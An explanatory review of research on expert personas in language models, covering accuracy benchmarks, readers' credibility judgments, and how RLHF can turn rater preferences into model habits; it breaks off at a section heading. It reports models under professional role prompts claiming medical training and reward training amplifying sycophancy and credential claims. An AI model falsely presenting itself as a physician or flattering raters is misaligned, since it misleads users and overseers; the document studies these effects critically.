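# Expert personas in language models: their effect on accuracy, on credibility, and on whether wrong answers are approved

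## What an expert persona is and why raters' reactions to it matter

A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. People often begin a request by assigning it a profession, as in "You are a cardiologist" or "Act as a tax lawyer". The professional character the model then adopts is called an expert persona, though a model can also adopt one without being asked. The practice of assigning personas spread soon after ChatGPT's release. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended it, and identifies 21 research papers that used personas to improve models' performance. People hope the persona will improve the answers, but it may only make them look better, and the people who score model answers may have trouble telling the difference.

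### One question, three experts

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. A good answer warns him against it because ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and the two together can harm the kidneys. An expert can enter this exchange at three points.

The developer may have put a role prompt, such as "You are an experienced physician", in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's user does not normally see. The man then reads an ordinary paragraph about ibuprofen and never learns that anyone assigned a role. The answer may instead open with "As a physician, I would advise against this", which is self-presented expertise, a claim of qualification or experience in the answer itself. Or the answer may contain no such claim, but the app shows "AI doctor" above it, which is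 an expertise label, a description of the source outside the answer.

A role prompt changes the model's input, so it can alter any part of the answer, including the advice about ibuprofen, but the man can react only to what appears on his screen. Adding "As a physician" to a finished answer leaves the advice unchanged. (If the model writes those words itself, the rest of the answer may change too, so a clean experiment adds them by hand.) A label changes none of the text, so it cannot make the advice more accurate, though it may well change what the man does next.

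A result about an expert persona's effect on accuracy, credibility or the approval of wrong answers does not carry over to the other two. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared expert personas with a no-role baseline, meaning the same model and question with no persona in the prompt, on 21,575 test questions and nine models. Software checked the answers against a key and no reader took part, so the test cannot show whether anyone would have trusted the answers more.

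Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, did the reverse. They told 1,502 US adults that a piece of health advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and asked them to rate its credibility from 1 to 5. Some of the advice ran against common expectations, but all of it was accurate, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether a label makes people more likely to accept bad advice. The labels also differ in several ways at once. The "AI nurse" is a machine, unlike the human nurse, and a specialist without a famous name, unlike ChatGPT. In Liu and Zhang's *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (2026), 491 participants judged a "professional" or a "general-purpose" health AI without seeing any of its answers, so the study measured what people expect of a product.

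A role prompt can make a model present itself as an expert, but not reliably. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen downloadable models questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" With no role, or with the role of a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of replies. Under four professional roles they did so in 36.2%, and some replies described medical school and surgical residencies. The rate ranged from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Because Diep's questions prompted the models to talk about their backgrounds, these figures don't show how often a model asked about ibuprofen would call itself a physician. Anyone who uses a role prompt and wants to know whether readers saw a claim to a credential needs to check the answers.

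### Being right and being believed

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a known correct answer. Perceived credibility is how believable or competent a reader judges an answer or its source to be, whether or not the answer is right. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, describe credibility as somebody's evaluation of a person or a piece of information, not a property of either. They say users can make a "gullibility error" by believing a computer product that does not deserve it, or an "incredulity error" by rejecting one that deserves to be believed.

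The two-by-two table below shows the two errors, using invented numbers. A rater, a person who scores model answers for evaluation or training, must accept or reject each of 100 answers, 70 of which are right. "As a physician" is then added to all 100, and nothing else changes. In each cell, the first number is the count without the claim and the second is the count with it.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
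|---|---|---|
| **70 right answers** | 60, then 66 | 10, then 4 (incredulity errors) |
| **30 wrong answers** | 12, then 21 (gullibility errors) | 18, then 9 |

Accuracy stays at 70%. Approvals rise from 72 to 87, so the system looks better to someone who counts only approvals. But the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as right, rises from 40% to 70%. An answer's approval bonus is the extra approval it gains from its presentation, with its correctness held fixed. Here the bonus is about 9 percentage points for right answers and 30 for wrong ones.

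In this example, the rater reached the correct verdict 78 times before the change and 75 times after it. The drop is small because the claim led the rater to approve six more right answers as well as nine more wrong ones. A rater's overall accuracy can therefore barely change even when the rater approves many more wrong answers, so an evaluator has to count right and wrong answers separately to detect this.

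### Why a credential persuades

Psychologists studied the effect of a source's reputation long before chatbots existed. In the classic experiment, described in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed topics, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. The same article carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. The named source for the submarine article was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students considered trustworthy, or *Pravda*, which 1.3% did.

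The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz items correct. But their opinions moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and only 6.6% with a distrusted one. The article on the future of movie theaters showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Four weeks later the gap had closed, as agreement with the trusted sources fell and agreement with the distrusted ones grew.

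A less famous result from the same experiment is more relevant to raters. Hovland and Weiss also asked students whether the facts in the article justified its conclusion, which is roughly what a rater has to decide. The source named at the end of the article affected their answers. Among students who already agreed with the article, 71.7% said yes when the source was trusted and 51.2% when it was not. Among the rest, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%.

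The experiment had no neutral condition, in which an article carried no name, so it cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name made readers more likely to believe an article or *Pravda*'s made them less likely to. Hovland and Weiss acknowledge this in a footnote. The experiment also sorted sources by trustworthiness alone, whereas later researchers generally divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* defines expertise as a communicator's qualifications or ability to know the truth about a topic, and trustworthiness in terms of the motive to tell it. A source can rate high on one and low on the other. "As a physician" claims expertise, but a reader who knows that a program wrote the sentence also knows that the claim is false, and might reasonably judge the source less trustworthy.

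Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, helps explain why people rely on such cues by distinguishing two ways to judge a message. Readers can work through the arguments, which is reliable but takes effort, or apply a rule of thumb, such as that what experts say is usually true. Chaiken expected readers to work through the arguments when they cared about getting the answer right, and the experiments supported this. Students who thought they would have to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Students with nothing at stake were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments. The experiments varied likability, not expertise, so they support the general mechanism more than the particular rule about experts.

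Other readers want to check the content but can't. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, a literature review, describes how such people replace the question "What is true?" with "Whom do I believe?" This is sensible when credentials are hard to get, since a real physician usually knows more about ibuprofen than the patient does. But a model can write "As a physician" in front of any answer, so the claimed credential is a poor reason to believe it.

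The size of the effect depends on the reader. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled experiments that compared credible with non-credible sources and measured attitudes at least twice. Credible sources persuaded more, by a modest 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations depending on the statistical model. Among people with no prior attitude on the issue, the difference was 0.75 for those with low or moderate knowledge of it and 0.46 for those with high knowledge. Among people who already held an attitude, it was 0.33 or less. A rater without medical training who sees the ibuprofen question for the first time belongs to the group with the 0.75 difference.

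But these figures probably overstate how much more persuasive "As a physician" would make a chatbot. The researchers compared credible sources with discredited ones rather than anonymous ones, and they left out experiments in which participants had not noticed the difference in credibility. They also measured agreement with a position, not whether people approved wrong answers as correct.

### How a rater's choice becomes a model's habit

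If raters only wrote report cards, a soft spot for credentials would spoil some report cards. But developers also train on what raters choose. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and in its standard form it begins with two answers to the same question and a rater who picks the better one. After many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score so that differences in score predict the raters' picks. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

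P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of half a point means that raters pick A about 62% of the time.

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(β × score). Here β is how strongly training favors high-scoring answers.

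Suppose the model has two answers to the ibuprofen question that are equally good and initially equally likely, and one begins "As a physician". Raters prefer that one 62 to 38, so it scores half a point more. At β = 1, the trained model gives it 62% of the time, matching the raters' preference. At β = 4, it gives it 88% of the time. Training has turned a mild preference, which perhaps no single rater would notice, into the model's usual behaviour. The same arithmetic applies if the answer with the credential is wrong, as long as raters prefer it by the same margin.

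Training of this kind reweights answers that the model already produces, and Shapira and colleagues show that the shift approaches zero when the original model almost never, or almost always, shows the behavior. If "As a physician" appears in 1% of answers at the start, the same push at β = 4 raises it to about 7%. Raters' bias may therefore have little effect on models that readily say they are AI when given no role, but it could have more effect if a role prompt during training makes claims of expertise more common. This is an inference. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Their mathematics covers any trait of an answer, but only data on raters can show whether they favor claimed expertise.

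Raters' random mistakes are less of a worry than biases most of them share, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how shared biases can survive training and grow stronger under it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among common errors in preference data, with fact-checking and expert labels among the remedies. Where a program can check the result directly, as with software tests or formal proofs, developers can reward correctness without using raters. Such a check is rarely available for advice about a sore knee and a blood-pressure drug.

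### Three questions

Researchers can test whether an expert persona improves accuracy without any readers, by comparing a role prompt with a no-role baseline on questions with known answers. To test whether it raises perceived credibility, they have to show readers the same answer with and without the claim or label of expertise. A direct test of whether it leads raters to approve more wrong answers would vary claimed expertise and correctness together and record the raters' verdicts. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so any answer to this third question has to rely on experiments that each address part of it.

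## How to test whether an expert role prompt improves accuracy

Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot wants to know whether the role prompt "You are an experienced physician" makes its answers more accurate. Asking one question about ibuprofen with and without the prompt would show very little, because the two answers might differ by chance, the prompt might help with painkillers but hurt with antibiotics, and the developer might prefer the reply that sounds more like a doctor. Comparing the role prompt with a no-role baseline on many questions is better, but the developer still needs several controls, because scores can change for reasons unrelated to medicine.

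### Questions and baseline

The questions usually come from benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with an answer key. The model has to end its response in a fixed format, such as "Answer: C", and a program compares the letter with the key. Because the program checks only the letter, an expert tone cannot raise the score.

Such a test covers only questions with a short, checkable answer. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026), a test of long role prompts for scientific work, points out that fixed marking rules cannot grade the design of an experiment or the clarity of an explanation. They can also mark a right answer wrong because of its format. If the role prompt leads the model to write "As a physician, I would choose C" where the program expects "Answer: C", measured accuracy falls even though the model picked the right option. A careful tester therefore counts answers the program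 cannot read separately from wrong ones.

At least three of the 21 earlier papers that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed lacked a no-role baseline, so readers cannot tell whether the persona improved the scores.

Many models come with a default system prompt, so "no role" can mean either that prompt or an empty one. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested both on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. On MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the model scored 68.4% with the default prompt and 64.0% with the empty one, though neither included an expert role. A developer who replaces the default with "You are an experienced physician" removes one prompt and adds another, and needs both baselines to separate the two effects.

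### Paraphrases and irrelevant personas

A model may also score a little higher with one wording than another, even when the two mean nearly the same thing, as with "You are a physician" and "Imagine you are a physician". Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured this variation in seven models with 30 versions of the phrase "helpful assistant". Because the versions mean the same thing, any differences in their scores come from wording alone. If the physician prompt scores within the same range, the developer has no reason to credit its medical content for any improvement.

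The 30 versions mostly scored close to the no-persona baseline, while 162 other personas varied more. The widest gap between two personas was 38.56 points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. The best persona there was "asexual person" and the worst was "person with fascism ideology", so the gap shows that personas can change a model's answers, but not whether professional expertise improves them.

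An irrelevant persona controls for the effect of adding text to the prompt, since added text of any kind can change a score. If "You are an expert in health" and "Your favorite color is green" each gain two points over the baseline, expertise didn't cause the gain. For a long role prompt, the control should be about equally long. Kassis compared each profession's instructions with instructions of similar length from an unrelated field, and also with a general guide to scientific rigor.

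These controls exposed a large false gain in Kassis's test. On one benchmark, SuperGPQA, the model provider's servers failed to return an answer 27.9% of the time with the short baseline prompt, but only 1.2% of the time with the long professional one. If missing answers were counted as wrong, expertise appeared to raise accuracy from 54.0% to 71.6%. But the instructions for an unrelated profession scored 71.9%, and the general guide 72.2%. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, the baseline scored 71.4% and the matched profession 72.2%.

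### Telling a real gain from luck

Running the role prompt and the baseline on the same questions lets a tester compare the results question by question with McNemar's test. The test uses only the questions that the model answered correctly under one prompt but not the other. If the role prompt has no real effect on accuracy, changes from wrong to right should be about as common as changes from right to wrong.

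The table below shows invented results for two models on 1,000 questions. Each model gets 700 right without the role prompt and 715 right with it.

| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the role does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 45 | 30 | about 11% |
| **Model B** | 17 | 2 | less than 0.1% |

Both models gain 1.5 points, but only Model B's results are good evidence of a real effect. A test based only on the totals, 700 and 715, would miss this effect because it doesn't account for both scores coming from the same questions.

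Luz de Araujo and Roth used Cochran's Q test, which extends the same idea to many prompts at once. They found significant differences among personas for every model and benchmark, but the test can show only that some personas differ, not that the expert personas are better. Kassis also used the bootstrap, which draws thousands of random samples from the test questions and recalculates the difference each time. This gives a range of plausible values for the difference, which is more useful to a developer than knowing only whether it is significant.

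Testing many roles also produces false positives. If 162 roles have no effect, about eight will still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The tester can set a stricter threshold, or pick the best role on one set of questions and test it on another. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report gains of up to 44 points in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. However, they show only the best role and wording for each model and benchmark, and they ran no paired tests.

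A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. When Kassis ran 280 questions three times, the professional prompt's score differed from the baseline by +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points. Someone who had stopped after the first run might have concluded that the prompt slightly improved accuracy.

### An early test of 162 roles

The best-known early test is *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). The researchers gave 2,410 MMLU questions to nine models from four openly available families: FLAN-T5, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They tested 162 roles, including 112 occupations as well as relatives, friends and colleagues. They assigned each role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and to the person it was addressing ("You are talking to a lawyer"), and also tested a version of each prompt that began with "Imagine".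 In the control condition, the model saw only the question.

None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy compared with a prompt that had no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. No role significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B. (The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.) Larger models were not more responsive to roles overall, although more roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller Llama-3 model.

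Roles from the right field, such as a lawyer rather than a doctor for questions about law, scored 0.4 percentage points higher than roles from the wrong field. The difference was statistically significant, but a developer would hardly notice it, and it compares one role with another rather than with the baseline.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether software could pick a suitable role for each question. They trained one small model to identify a question's field, which it did correctly 78.1% of the time, then used the role that had worked best on other questions in that field. They trained another model to predict the best role directly, and also tried the role closest in meaning to the question. Most of these methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

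Accuracy rose a great deal when Zheng and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best role for each question afterward. They take this to mean that some role can lead to the right answer for a given question, but luck would produce much of the same gain. Ten independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, and the researchers had 162 roles to choose from. The roles' answers were certainly not independent guesses, so luck would produce a smaller gain than that calculation implies, but picking roles this way still cannot show that any role added knowledge.

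Their main test was a regression that estimated each role's effect while allowing for differences between models, but it did not pair the answers by question, which made small effects harder to detect. For a single model with about 70% accuracy, an unpaired comparison on 2,410 questions has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points. Pooling several models and wordings narrows this, but the test could still have missed a real gain of about a point. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large, general benefit from these roles than against a small one.

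Luz de Araujo and Roth's persona rankings on MMLU were similarly uneven. "Psychologist" ranked first on psychology questions, and the no-persona baseline ranked third. On health questions, the baseline ranked first. Eleven health occupations, including doctor, nurse and surgeon, ranked about 59th on average, and the best of them ranked fourth.

### Three measures of what a persona should do

By 2025, Luz de Araujo and colleagues had set out how a persona should affect a model's accuracy and turned those expectations into three measures. They write M(p, T) for the model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) for its accuracy with no persona.

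Expertise Advantage is the difference between the two:

Advantage(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Telling a model that it is an expert in the right subject should raise its accuracy or leave it unchanged. The researchers do not require a gain, because a good model should do its best without being told that it is an expert.

Robustness concerns details that should not matter, such as a name or a favorite color. It is the worst Advantage found among a group of such personas:

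Robustness(T) = the minimum of Advantage(p, T) over all irrelevant personas p

Robustness should be zero. If a model scores 70% with no persona, 71% as "Kai", 69% as "Larissa" and 62% as "Victor", its Robustness is −8 points, because its lowest score with a persona is 8 points below its score without one.

Fidelity concerns details that should matter, such as level of education. The researchers rank the personas by how well they ought to do, rank them again by how well they did, and compare the rankings with Kendall's τ:

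Fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Fidelity is 1 when the experts' scores follow the expected order and −1 when that order is completely reversed. Suppose a general math expert scores 70%, an algebra expert 73% and an expert in one branch of algebra 72%. The general expert comes last, as expected, so two of the three pairs are in the right order. The other two experts are in the wrong order, so Fidelity is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A faithful model would also do worse when told that it is uneducated, which is desirable only if the user wants a realistic character. Someone who only wants right answers can ignore Fidelity.

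The tests covered 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert prompts named one subject for the whole task, as in "You are an expert in biology". For others, a language model wrote three expert descriptions for each question, from broad to niche, such as experts in history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

Depending on the model and the type of expert, expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. This range overstates the benefit because it counts a persona that does nothing as a success. In the best case, Llama-3.1-70B never did significantly worse with the question-specific experts, and it improved on ten of the 27 tasks (37%) with experts of middling specialization. With niche experts, Gemma-2-27b, a Google model, did significantly worse on six tasks (22%) and better on three.

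Across all the models, fixed expert personas had no significant effect on accuracy on average, while question-specific ones improved it significantly. Each step toward greater specialization added about 0.8 points. Expert personas helped or made no difference on history questions in every model, but hurt or made no difference on physics and engineering questions.

The gains from question-specific experts may come from hints in the prompt rather than from the expert role. A prompt that calls the model an expert in elastic collisions also identifies the topic of the question. One task required models to rely on a supplied passage over what they had learned in training. A sample niche expert for that task was skilled at using a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is practically an instruction for solving the task. A tester could separate the effect of the hint from that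 of the role by adding a control prompt such as "This question is about elastic collisions", which doesn't mention an expert. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not include such a control.

Irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. Accuracy usually fell, with the largest drops reaching almost 30 points. Robustness exaggerates small effects because it takes the worst result from twelve names or six colors. Even if the names are harmless, the worst of twelve will usually score slightly below the baseline by chance, but chance cannot plausibly explain a loss of 30 points. Larger models did no better. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with 70 billion parameters or more and tended to make smaller ones worse.

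In 3% to 14% of tasks, every irrelevant persona beat the baseline. A developer who tested only "You are an expert in biology" on those tasks might have credited the biology persona with a gain that "Your favorite color is blue" would also have produced.

### A larger loss on MMLU

Hu and colleagues reported a more negative result in March 2026. They wrote expert prompts in three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest prompt and 66.3% with the longest. The test had 14,042 questions, so chance in which questions were included cannot explain a drop this large. But each role had only one wording at each length, so the test cannot show whether other wordings would have the same effect.

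The researchers suggest that a persona may put the model into an instruction-following mode that weakens its recall of facts it learned earlier. Their tests support this only indirectly. Accuracy fell more with longer personas and in models trained more heavily to obey system prompts. Both patterns fit the explanation, but they would also appear if any long text before the question disrupted the answer. The researchers did not test an equally long passage without a persona or look inside the models for the supposed mode.

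Their results by model and subject also raise doubts about how much of the loss comes from the expertise in the prompts. They had no expert prompt for two of MMLU's four subject groups and used a "helpful assistant" prompt for those instead. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with no added persona and then with the prompt they assigned to each group.

| Subject group | Assigned prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
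|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | STEM expert | 68.3, then 68.3 | 50.9, then 48.4 | 58.9, then 45.1 |
| Humanities | Humanities scholar | 63.6, then 63.6 | 54.6, then 54.4 | 65.1, then 50.6 |
| Social sciences | Helpful assistant | 82.7, then 78.1 | 69.5, then 66.3 | 77.3, then 21.8 |
| Other | Helpful assistant | 76.4, then 70.7 | 67.1, then 66.4 | 74.2, then 68.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only in the groups where the prompt described it as a helpful assistant, and not in the two groups with a real expert prompt. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell little in most groups. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 14 points with each expert prompt, but its largest drop, to 21.8% in the social sciences, came with a prompt that didn't mention an expert.

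That score is also lower than the 25% a model would get by guessing among four options. A prompt about being helpful is very unlikely to have erased what the model knew about economics or psychology. The low score may be partly due to how Hu and colleagues scored the answers. They showed the model five solved examples and then the question, and software checked which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most likely to come next, so the model never wrote an answer. This method is common and efficient, but text before the examples can change which letter the model rates most likely without changing the answer it would have written.

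The loss in accuracy seems to come from having a persona in front of the question, and to have little to do with whether it is the right expert. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.9% across all twelve prompts, whatever the subject, compared with 69.0% for the matched prompts and 71.7% for the baseline. Mistral-7B scored 58.4% both across all twelve prompts and with the matched ones. Llama-3.1-8B did better across all twelve, at 49.1%, than with the matched prompts, at 46.3%.

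### Why the two results differ

The choice of models alone does not explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested only small models, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues went up to 72 billion parameters, but both studies included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' 2025 tests, no model did significantly worse on more than 22% of tasks with an expert persona. In Hu and colleagues' 2026 tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 points on MMLU as a whole. The benchmark alone does not explain the disagreement either, because Zheng and colleagues also used MMLU questions and found that none of their roles had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

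The two studies also differed in method. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) had the models write their answers and extracted the chosen option from the text, while Hu and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters. The 2025 prompts described an expert in a specific subject in one sentence, while the 2026 prompts covered broad fields and ran to as many as 150 tokens. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time on the same questions, so we can't say how much each contributes to the difference in results.

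For a chatbot that writes out its advice, the 2025 result is the better guide, because its test is closer to what the chatbot does. The 2026 result is still a useful warning that a persona is not automatically harmless. A developer whose system reads off a model's probabilities, for instance to sort patient messages into categories, should take it more seriously. (Hu and colleagues also report gains in style and format, and a different pattern in models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.)

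### Newer models

The models in these studies came out between 2022 and early 2025. In September 2026, Kassis tested a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on questions with an answer key. The experiment drew on a public library of 503 professional profiles, each a manual of about 2,500 words describing how an expert, such as an experienced neurologist, frames problems and checks results. Kassis matched 100 of these profiles to questions from nine scientific tasks and compared five system prompts: "You are a helpful assistant", the first sentence of the matching profile, the full profile, a profile from an unrelated field, and the general guide to rigor.

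On the 4,488 questions that the model answered under all five conditions, the full profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline on average, with a 95% range from −1.5 to +0.2. The unrelated profile scored 0.3 points above the full profile. The full profile's opening sentence, which is the closest condition to an ordinary role prompt, scored 0.5 points above the full profile and about 0.1 points below the baseline. Calling the model an experienced neurologist therefore made almost no difference to its accuracy.

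On MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level medicine, the profiles lowered scores by 2.2 points, with a range from −4.5 to −0.3. But that range excludes zero under only one of two reasonable ways of calculating it, and with nine tasks, one such result could easily be chance.

The profiles had a more definite effect on computing use. With them, the model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as much, and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. The extra use mattered in a separate test of 60 bioinformatics problems, which the model had to solve by analyzing data files within a fixed budget of time and tokens. It solved 56.7% with the baseline prompt and 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile. The system resent the profile at every step, which used up the budget sooner. Among the first-round attempts that finished in time, the success rates were almost identical, at 87.8% and 87.9%, though the prompt also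 affected which attempts finished.

Kassis works for K-Dense, the organization that made the profiles, so he had no obvious motive to find them useless. The experiment is limited because it covers only one model, at a low reasoning setting, and the baseline prompt also assigns a mild role.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several versions of Qwen3.5. The researchers ran requests in which real users had assigned a role, with and without the role. With the role, ratings for factual correctness rose for seven of the eight models, by up to 9.1 points on a percentage scale, and fell by 4.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, another language model rated the answers using a checklist but no answer key, so it may have given credit for sounding expert.

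In one part of the experiment, software checked whether the models obeyed explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. All eight models obeyed less often with a persona, by 17 to 30 points. An answer-key test depends on the model ending its reply in the required form, so a tester could easily mistake a formatting error by these models for a medical one.

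## Why some studies report gains from expert roles

Zheng and colleagues found no role that significantly beat a plain question, and Kassis found almost no effect in a much newer model. But other researchers report that expert roles help, in one case by 44 percentage points. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some of the positive studies measured something other than accuracy, and others compared the expert prompt with a baseline that was low for reasons unrelated to expertise.

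### Answers that a judge preferred

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 describe a suitable expert for every request. They showed the model three example requests, each with a description of the ideal person to answer it, and asked for a similar description for a new request. For "Describe the structure of an atom", GPT-3.5 described a physicist who specializes in atomic structure. They then put this description in front of the request and asked the model to answer.

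In over a hundred words, the description assigned a profession and also named protons, neutrons, electron shells and the forces inside an atom, which gave the model an outline of a good answer. The resulting answer covered the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, which the description had mentioned and the ordinary answer left out.

The main evidence for the method was a comparison of 500 pairs of answers, judged by GPT-4 without an answer key. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer in 48.5% of pairs and the ordinary one in 23%, with no winner in the other 28.5%. It may have detected some factual errors, but a preference can also reflect detail, style or length. Across all 52,000 requests, the expert answers averaged 138 words and the ordinary ones 108. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but it could have swayed the judge even if the added content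 was wrong. With a fixed instruction to answer as an expert in the relevant field, the average was only 109 words, so the extra length seems to come from the detailed descriptions and not from the word "expert".

Claimed credentials probably explain little of the preference, because the researchers deleted openings such as "As a physicist specializing in atomic structure" from the answers that had them.

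Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested whether the method also makes models answer correctly more often. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 750 questions from five reasoning benchmarks, after screening the questions by hand for errors. Each model had to put its final answer after a marker, and the researchers graded the answers with software, GPT-4o and manual checks.

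Expert prompts raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which is not statistically significant (p = .21) but is compatible with a true gain of about two points. The replication also did not copy the original exactly. Its sample expert for a common-sense question is someone who makes complicated ideas simple, which is much vaguer than the atomic physicist. A more specific expert might have done better.

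Both results can be right, because a detailed expert description may produce answers that a judge prefers while hardly changing how often the final answer is correct.

### Roles that prompt step-by-step work

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, measured accuracy on twelve reasoning benchmarks. They gave the model a role, such as an excellent math teacher with the user as a student, and collected several replies accepting it. They kept the reply that seemed most in character and put it, along with the role, before every question as an earlier exchange in the conversation.

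With a 2023 version of ChatGPT, role-play scored higher than the plain question on ten benchmarks and slightly lower on two where the plain question already scored above 97%. The table gives accuracy in percent on six of the twelve, along with a second baseline that adds "Let's think step by step" to the question.

| Benchmark | Plain question | Step by step | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
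| Tracking a flipped coin | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

Role-play produced the largest gains on the letter, coin and object tasks, the only ones of the twelve where ChatGPT did not write out its reasoning unprompted. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning. The explicit instruction to reason step by step also produced large gains on these tasks, and it beat role-play on two of them. In the coin task, the researchers gave the model the role of the coin rather than an expert.

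On AQuA-RAT and SVAMP, ChatGPT already wrote out its reasoning without a role, and Kong and colleagues think the role improved the reasoning itself. But their test of other roles suggests that expertise accounts for only part of the gain. On AQuA-RAT, the math teacher scored 63.8%, while a police officer and a farmer both scored 59.8%. Roles unrelated to algebra therefore produced about 60% of the improvement, and the remaining four points are ten of the benchmark's 254 questions. On SVAMP, a writer scored 82.0%, nearly as much as the teacher, but a doctor scored 74.4%, just below the baseline.

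The wording of the role also affected accuracy. A bare "you are a math teacher" scored 57.1% on AQuA-RAT, and the researchers reached 63.8% by praising the teacher, adding a student and including an enthusiastic reply. The last addition, an invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics, raised the score by 2.4 points, or six questions. The researchers compared these wordings on the same questions they used for the headline result, so some of the gain may be luck.

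The study also tested whether longer prompts alone explain the improvement. On the last-letter task, accuracy was 60.8% with the role and no reply, between 69.4% and 75.6% with a generic offer of help added, and 84.2% with an in-character reply instead. The in-character reply was the shortest of the replies, so length does not explain the improvement. However, it also restated the task, which the generic replies did not, so the test cannot separate the effect of playing a role from that of reading the instructions twice.

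If a role helps mainly by prompting step-by-step reasoning, it should help less in models that reason this way by default. Consistent with this, Vaugrante and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy by 0% on average across six models. With the phrase, GPT-4o wrote 931 characters per answer instead of 531, but its accuracy barely changed.

### The gain of 44 points

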